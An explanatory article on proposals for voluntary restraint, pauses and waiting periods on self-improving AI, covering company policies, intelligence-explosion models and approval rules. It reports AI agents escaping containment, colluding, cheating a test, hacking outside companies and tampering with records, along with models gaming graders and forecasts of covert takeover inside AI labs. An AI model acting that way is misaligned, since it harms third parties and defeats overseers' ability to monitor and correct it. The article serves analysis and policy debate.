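# Voluntary restraint and moratoria on self-improving AI that acts in the world

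## What are developers being asked to refrain from?

Voluntary restraint on self-improving AI is the proposal that companies should forgo or delay building AI that can both make itself more capable and act in the world. The worry behind it is decades old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged his profession to give up whole lines of research. Companies began to address the question in their policies in 2026, after developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that their existing models were doing a growing share of the work on the next ones.

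People who favour restraint want different things. Joy wanted some research never to happen, while Anthropic has committed itself to a fourteen-day delay. The positions between these are easier to understand if you know how developers make a model and at which stages they use the previous one.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. Developers set these numbers by training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program guesses each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly when the guess is off. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a broken program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The research group Epoch AI combines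 many tests of ability into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time the leading laboratories began to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. That level rises every few months, so a rule needs a more stable criterion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only where the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The computation threshold measures what goes into a model, so a developer that learned to train with less computation could build a frontier model that the rules don't cover.

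In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computers and monitor the training. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Models took on this work gradually. From 2023, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them in by hand. By 2025 Claude was editing whole files, and by 2026 it was running code and handing hours of work to other copies of itself.

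In one episode from the essay, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the agents designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring scheme, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

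Self-improvement is the use of an AI system to make itself or its successors more capable, with any amount of human help. This deliberately broad definition doesn't require a system to modify itself. In both cases, Claude was helping people make, or learn how to make, another model, rather than rewriting its own parameters. At the extreme, full recursive self-improvement means that an AI builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human taking part. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached that point, though by then Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adopting. *RSI Is the New AGI* quoted or summarised several observers who stressed the large gap between an agent that carries out engineers' requests and a system that runs the whole enterprise. The two sides disagree about how fast this gap is closing, though neither seems to dispute that it exists.

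### From answering to acting

On its own, a model only produces text. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. It differs from a model mostly in the ordinary software around the model. The developer supplies a goal and a list of permitted commands. When the model's output contains a command, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces another command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Developers also train models to do this well, but the same parameters can be used in both a chatbot and an agent.

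Most of what agents do is trivial. A significant action is one whose effect on the world is large enough that a rule of restraint should cover it, though where to draw that line is disputed. Almost any definition would include the case OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, in which its agents got out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

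Acting and self-improvement can occur separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Does not act on the world | Acts on the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not improve itself** | An early chatbot answering a question | OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face |
| **Improves itself** | A model drafting training code for its successor, which an engineer checks and runs | A future agent that trains its own successor while connected to the open internet |

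The restraint targets the bottom right-hand cell, but confining it to that cell is harder than the table suggests. First, the cells classify uses of a model, and a single model can have uses in all of them. The Claude that answers a customer's question may also be repairing a training run. A developer therefore has to limit how it uses models that it also sells, and cannot comply just by declining to build a particular one. Second, the boundary between the columns depends on containment, which may fail. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the left-hand column, but they did not. The possibility of such failures is a reason to restrict self-improvement even in systems that supposedly have no outside access, as some of the proposals below do.

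### Stopping, pausing and slowing down

Relinquishment means giving up a technology for good. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop on a defined activity, for a set time or until set conditions are met. A moratorium with an end date, like the six-month pause that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute sought in 2023, expires whether or not anyone has made the technology safer. One with an exit condition ends when developers have shown something, for example that they can reliably control the system. How much this second kind restrains developers depends largely on how the condition is worded. If nobody can ever meet it, the moratorium amounts to relinquishment, and if anybody can meet it in a week, the moratorium restrains them very little.

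Pauses also differ in whether they depend on other developers. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops regardless of what others do. OpenAI did this on a small scale when, as Axios reported, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to halt its own model training. A conditional pause begins or continues only if other developers stop too. Anthropic offered one in June, saying it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that one laboratory could stop immediately on its own, but argued that this would mostly change who was ahead.

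Some developers have set themselves capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, written down in advance, at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, explains how a company might find out whether a model has reached one. For biological weapons, assessors could have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

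Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Supporting that request did not require wanting a slowdown yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November and asked for an actual slowdown, but rejected anything stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His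 position is slightly at odds with the company's June essay, which treated a temporary pause as an option worth having.

The narrowest request is for a waiting period, a fixed time after a model is trained during which developers may not use it to make future models more capable. It does not restrict training itself. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry and adopted 14 for Anthropic. The restriction covers the whole bottom row of the table above, whether or not the model can act on the outside world. Gould and Bostock (2026) pointed out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during the wait, because staff keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

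Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, suggested a limit that would bind only one company. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. This doesn't quite follow, because a rival using the leader's model could overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier and pass the duty to the rival. Howard does not favour a slowdown himself, but was pressing those who say they do to accept what they would have to give up.

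All these arrangements need someone to look inside the companies. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, came close to this role when a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said they could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Giving evaluators access therefore does not guarantee that the public can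 check their reasoning.

### From Good's machine to company policy

The idea that machines might improve themselves beyond human control is nearly as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and eventually to take control. The standard version of the argument, however, is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it is short enough to set out in full:

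1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The premises support the claim that a better machine would follow, but not how much better it would be or how soon it would arrive. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement, however many generations followed, so there would be no explosion. More intelligence also does not by itself supply more chips. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, raised a related practical objection in 2026 when he cited "data and compute bottlenecks".

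Good argued for building such a machine early, not for restraint. He held that human survival depended on it, provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In an earlier piece, Good (1962) considered a machine too "selfish" to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He did worry that several such machines might come into conflict, and thought it desirable to have just one eventually, under the control of the United Nations.

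*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) calls for relinquishment, which means not developing technologies Joy judged too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was writing about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He was alarmed that their products could copy themselves, so that one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought runaway copying inside computer networks was less serious, because at worst it would disable machines or take down a network. He considered technical shields but rejected them because a defence strong enough to work would be about as dangerous as the threat. For instance, a nanotechnological immune system for the planet might attack the living things it was meant to protect.

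Joy's precedent was the unilateral and unconditional American decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them is arming its future enemies. The same reasoning could apply to an AI model that thieves can copy. Joy recognised that the technologies that worried him were commercial, whereas biological weapons had no customers. He expected verification to be harder the more difficult it was to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. He accepted that the inspections needed would reduce privacy and the protection of trade secrets, and he wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code and blow the whistle on violations even at great personal sacrifice.

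Other technologists were not persuaded. Danny Hillis, who had built one of the most powerful parallel computers of the day, told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on Extropy.org that May, a critic accused Joy of ignoring earlier thinking about future technologies and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. The first criticism does not weaken Joy's argument. The second is more serious because it addresses the weakest point in his precedent. He had no example of an industry giving up a profitable technology that its competitors could still build.

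For some years after that, the question was raised mainly by researchers outside the large companies. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, explains that the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up Good's argument and set out to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Later, the companies began raising it too. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

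In the Anthropic Institute's essay, which followed in June 2026, Favaro and Clark asked for the means to slow or pause development and a way to confirm that everyone had done so. They thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They left open what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would judge. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think the essay was "a genuine call to slow down". Outsiders can't easily judge whether the request is sincere, but The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that a company that offers to stop once its rivals agree will keep building until they do.

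## Why might it be wrong to build AI that improves itself and acts?

The case for restraint does not depend on whether Anthropic's request was sincere. It is an argument about the technology, and someone with no stake in any AI company could make it:

1. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, their capability may grow faster than people can test it.
2. Errors in a system's goals may pass to the successors it helps to build.
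3. A system that acts on the world may do serious harm before anyone corrects it.
4. It is wrong to expose people to grave and possibly permanent harm when waiting would reduce the danger at a tolerable cost.
5. So developers should not yet build AI that both improves itself and acts on the world.

Steps 1 to 3 are predictions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) defend versions of all three in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies and to develop ways of constraining it, but they do not go as far as step 5. Inferring a duty from a danger requires a moral claim like step 4. A developer could accept every prediction and still reject that claim because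 the benefits seem worth the risk.

Self-improvement and action in the world might each be dangerous alone, but the combination is worse because it undermines the two ordinary ways of dealing with a dangerous machine, repairing it after small failures and examining it before use. Repair works reasonably well on a system that acts but does not change, because a fault stays the same while engineers withdraw the model and retrain it. Examination works on a system that designs better AI but cannot affect anything outside the laboratory, because people can study each new design for as long as they like. If a system both acts and improves itself, engineers may be running a different model by the time they understand a fault, and the earlier model may have interfered with the tests they would use on the new one.

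The two abilities also overlap. An agent with access to a company's computers may be able to alter the data or code the company uses to train its next model, so an action confined to those computers can still affect every later system.

### Would progress speed up or fade?

Better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI, but progress gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already made and can't repeat: deleting duplicated text from the training data, and finding the right balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the possible outcomes using two terms from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In a "foom", each improvement in software leads to a more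 than proportional improvement in the research that follows, and progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the improvement in research is less than proportional, and progress slows.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, used a model that reduces this contest to one number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when developers double their total research to date. Software efficiency is how much AI work a developer can get out of a fixed set of chips.

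Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. For software efficiency to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

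| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First four doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12 months each |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |

Taken literally, r = 2 would imply infinitely many doublings within about 41 months, which is impossible. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that no number of brilliant researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to come before others. The formula is useful for telling whether progress accelerates, but it is a poor guide to how far that progress goes.

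Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, also estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculated that if such values persisted after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

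These estimates are less reliable than they look. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but researchers also borrow from other fields. For example, language models use a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the work that produced it. When they instead used OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers, they estimated r at slightly below 1. That method has a similar flaw, since OpenAI also learns from academics. If outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, as they think likely, the true r would be higher than their estimate.

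### What if research needs more chips?

The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking, but researchers also run experiments, which use chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. If more of one is of little use without more of the other, the feedback dies out once research computing runs short. In the strictest version of this case, a high r makes no difference.

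In a milder case, extra thinking partly makes up for a shortage of experiments. Ho and Whitfill guessed from how companies divide their research budgets that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research output by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). At their highest estimate, r = 1.9, the next doubling needs 1.44 times as much research, but research arrives only 1.26 times as fast, so the doubling takes about 14% longer than the last. On these assumptions, progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 3, and none of their central estimates comes close.

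One reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. That helps only if the experiments can stay small. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a runaway is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they have to. Researchers may learn little from a small experiment about what works in a frontier model, but they can already make some predictions from very small models, and may get better at it.

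Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, raised a different problem in October 2026. In the usual model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible. His own version separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. In his model, progress accelerates only if the returns on both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI researchers have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks.

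Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with margins of error wide enough to include values below 1 in both cases. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. His simulations leave out the computing needed for experiments and training, and including it would probably lower the 49%.

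Even at a value of 1.07, growth would not feel like an explosion for some time. By the formula above, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the previous one, and the doubling time would halve after about fifteen doublings. The evidence favours an explosion only slightly, if at all, but it doesn't rule one out, and step 1 of the argument is only that capability *may* outrun testing.

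AI progress could outpace testing even if it later fizzles. Ho and Whitfill note that r mainly determines what happens in the long run. Replacing human researchers with AI could produce an initial surge whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. A surge that faded after two years would be a fizzle in the economists' sense, but two years might be long enough for something to go wrong. Conversely, a developer that sees several generations of faster progress might conclude that acceleration will continue. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that this does not follow.

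How much speed matters depends on the kind of harm. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both use AI, so defenders might keep up. The two sides are less evenly matched in biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

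### How a fault could be passed on

Chan and colleagues warn that a system with faulty goals could "poison" the development of its successors. This could happen without any intent to sabotage them. For example, a model might learn in training to get its work past the grader without doing it properly. If its developers then ask it to write practice tasks and graders for the next model, and those graders have the same blind spot, the next model will earn high marks for exploiting it, and training will strengthen the habit. An engineer might notice this by reading a sample of the tasks. But engineers get less practice as AI takes over the work, and Chan and colleagues expect people to lose some of the expertise needed to find such faults.

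Speed makes this worse because it leaves people less time to find faults. If each generation had a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault over ten generations would be about 40%. People would have a decade to discover the problem if a new generation arrived every year, but only ten months if one arrived every month.

The 5% is invented, though, and the word "successor" may overstate how closely a new model resembles the one that built it. Developers can train a new model on different data and with different graders, so faults can disappear between generations as well as spread. Better AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Faults will accumulate only if they arise faster than people and their tools remove them. Nobody has observed a long chain of AI-built models from which to estimate these rates,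 so step 2 rests more on a plausible mechanism than on measurement.

Another reason for restraint would apply even if developers solved the technical problem of making AI do as they intend. A system that did exactly what its owners wanted could give them power that nobody else could check. Chan and colleagues imagine a state turning a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals attacking first to prevent it.

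### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The best evidence for step 3 comes from the breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two METR staff, including Cotra, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies risks from AI. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. The roughly 1,200 agents in the cybersecurity test were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, cooperated for days on ways to cheat, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

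Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had each broken out alone. The investigators saw few signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. Most of the tampering seemed aimed at an automated scorer, although some also affected the records the investigators were reading.

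The tampering shows that AI systems can damage the records people would use to discover a containment failure. The incident is also relevant to step 2. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cheating through these boards raised the agents' scores, training would have encouraged more of it.

However, the agents were not building their successors, so the incident was not a case of self-improvement getting out of control. It also doesn't show how easily ordinary precautions would have worked. One reader of Cotra's essay reasonably asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, and almost all their data came from a single week. Someone who thinks better-isolated computers would have prevented the incident can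 reasonably see it as a case for better isolation rather than a moratorium.

What a more capable system would have done is a matter of judgement. Cotra wrote in late August that, within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation might recruit newer models as they arrived, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control over how the company built its next systems. Each new model would then strengthen the operation, which makes the combination of acting and self-improvement especially dangerous. Cotra thought this could plausibly end in a takeover but gave no date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared a cruder attack, in which a similar group of agents might, within six to twelve months, take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions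 of dollars of damage.

Both forecasts assume that agents become more capable without becoming less prone to misbehave. That might be wrong, because developers learned about this behaviour in detail and have every reason to train against it. But such training might also teach models to misbehave less visibly, and Cotra worries that a future group of agents focused on fooling human investigators would leave no such clear warning.

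### Is catastrophe far away?

Some critics think the discussion is premature. In 2026 the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a group of internet-policy researchers, responded to Anthropic's call for the option of a pause by noting that, three years after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, AI was far more capable and widely used, yet humanity had survived and American unemployment was only 4.3%. IGP also disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous and all-powerful system. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts the researcher François Chollet among the critics. He expects diminishing returns or other basic limits to prevent the rapid emergence of AI beyond human control.

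IGP's objection works better against the most extreme forecasts than against step 3. Three years without a disaster are good evidence against anyone who predicted one in that time, but weaker evidence about systems that act, because the models of 2023 could hardly act at all. The argument for restraint also does not depend on an all-powerful system. A shortage of chips might stop AI from becoming vastly more intelligent than people and still leave it able to build Amodei's botnet.

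If dangerous systems are twenty years away, a moratorium now would sacrifice years of benefits, and researchers would spend that time studying models unlike the ones that eventually matter. Advocates of an early stop therefore need to believe that the danger is fairly close, or that nobody will be able to stop later. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Those extrapolations concern research ability and don't show that it would lead to catastrophe.

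### The cost of delay

If AI would bring cures sooner, some people will also die because developers held back. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable half a century ago.

About 60 million people die each year. If medicine developed with AI would prevent one in ten of these deaths, and a one-year moratorium would delay that medicine by a full year, the moratorium would lead to about six million deaths. But if development without restraint carries some risk of killing everyone, or about eight billion people, the moratorium would also prevent some expected deaths. The two numbers would be equal if the moratorium reduced that risk by roughly 0.075 percentage points, which is six million divided by eight billion.

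There is reason to doubt the calculation that favours delay, because it treats a tiny change in a probability that nobody can measure as if it were as certain as a death from cancer. If the year's delay achieves nothing, the six million will have died for no reason. If it gives a less careful rival the lead, the risk might rise. People also disagree about whether it is right to let identifiable patients die in order to slightly reduce a danger to everybody. Someone whose father is ill now may not find the losses from delay "tolerable", as step 4 describes them.

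But the calculation probably overstates the harm of a narrow restriction. A developer that stops using its models to build better models can still let doctors and biologists use them. Medicine would lose only the improvements that the next model would have brought. Laboratory work also takes time that AI cannot easily shorten. Chan and colleagues note that experiments, supply chains and regulation may prevent even superhuman AI from greatly accelerating technology. To the extent that they are right, delaying AI by a year would delay cures by less than a year. Relinquishment would do more harm, because it would give up the later cures altogether.

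### What would developers do with the time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, mainly because a delay that nobody uses only postpones the danger. The question then, he writes, was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not yet act coherently in the world, and were not capable of much deception or serious cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their goals would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

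Today's models show the behaviour that worries people, so researchers can provoke it, look for its causes and test remedies. Amodei calls these models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He also wants time for companies to put safeguards on each model, for outside evaluators to confirm that the safeguards are in place, and for the public to debate how society should use the technology.

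Some of the time could go towards settling the dispute about r. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes and comparing how much each discovers. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, a shortage of chips would be less likely to stop runaway self-improvement. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether methods that work in small models carry over to large ones. This second test needs so much computing that probably only the leading companies could do it properly.

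Amodei's answer to the objection is persuasive about alignment experiments but less so about everything else. Governments could have begun a public debate or worked out how to inspect AI companies in 2023, without any help from the models. Researchers in 2029 may also apply his comparison with bacteria to the models of 2026, as he does to those of 2023, and say that the important experiments were impossible then. If researchers learn more from each generation than from the last, they will always have a reason to build one more before stopping. He may favour slowing down over a pause for this reason, since a slower developer still gets new models to study.

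The same disagreement appears in a reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post raised the possibility that alignment research cannot advance without stronger models. A critic replied that it might well advance, since researchers have put hardly any effort into theory, and that developers could end the pause and proceed slowly if they turned out to need stronger models. The post also raised the question of how anyone would know when it was safe to end a pause. The critic answered that people who keep building have the same problem, since they don't know that it is safe to continue.

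Neither side can say in advance how long the research will take. But Amodei's "extra year or two" is much longer than the 126 days that Gould and Bostock expect to gain from a 60-day waiting period.

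## When does AI-assisted research become self-improvement?

Any rule under which developers stop, slow down or wait sixty days has to specify which uses of AI it restricts. If self-improvement means any use of AI that makes the next model more capable, the rule covers routine work that companies have done for years and that hardly anyone considers dangerous. If it means only full recursive self-improvement, the rule restricts nothing today and would apply only once people no longer took part in the research, when they might not understand it well enough to step in. The threshold has to be somewhere between the two, where the work changes gradually.

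### From data filters to successors

Amodei described both ends of this range, as quoted by Häggström in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). At one end, AI companies use models to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient or to write code that filters training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks may be possible in the near future. His colleague Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

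Some of the tests in *When AI builds itself* fall between these extremes. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set both the goal and the measure of success for this test.

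The agents that studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one had more freedom because they chose their own experiments. Anthropic measured the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, with about $18,000 of computing.

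Models are less good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course, showed several models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from the previous November. But in another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers go off course in, say, one decision out of ten, the model would have the better idea about 24% of the time overall. It could help a researcher who is stuck but would be a poor replacement for one.

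These examples are ordered by how independently the AI works, from less to more. The order might be quite different if they were ranked by their effect on the next model. If more efficient arithmetic lets the same chips do 20% more training, the company benefits however closely an engineer supervised the work, while an agent that designs a hundred experiments by itself may learn nothing. A rule might therefore try to limit people's loss of control over the research, the speed of the research, or both. Both concerns are part of the case for restraint, but a criterion that detects one problem can easily miss the other.

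### Requiring human approval

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. The first, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

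The words "be able to" make this stricter than it first appears, because a model that could design its successor unaided would cross the line even if its developer never let it try. The scientists also asked for assistance as well as approval, so somebody has to contribute to the work, though the scientists did not define how much.

Read literally, the red line would prohibit a harmless practice. Coding agents now start copies of themselves to divide up a job, with one searching the files while another writes, and the engineer approves the job but not each copy. The red line could also allow a laboratory in which AI does all the research while one employee supplies the computers and approves several hundred changes a day, because that employee has given approval and, in a minimal sense, assistance.

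Anthropic's experience suggests how a company could drift into this. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People have good reason to rely on a tool like that, but their own approval adds less as they rely on it more. A stricter rule could require whoever approves a change to be able to explain it, but an inspector would find that much harder to check than a signature.

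### Measuring AI's share of the research

A rule could instead limit how much of the research AI does. Code is the easiest part to count. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that reached its production software, and this seems sound as a count. The company counted the lines it could trace to Claude, and it thinks the result is a little low because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

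The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of the research AI leads. The share would be 100% if a researcher made every decision and had Claude type the code, and zero if people typed every line but took all their ideas from a model.

More code does not mean proportionately more research either. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, such jobs made up 27% of the work that staff did with Claude. In April 2026 Claude did valuable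 work, mostly maintenance, making more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the speed-up in research from the eightfold figure, using assumptions that some colleagues reject. A reader of the post worked through the simplest case, in which researchers used to spend half their time coding and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase would then mean at least four times as much code per project, unless AI had sped up the other half of the work too. The extra code may replace slower ways of finding things out, or much of it may be padding, but the line count is the same either way.

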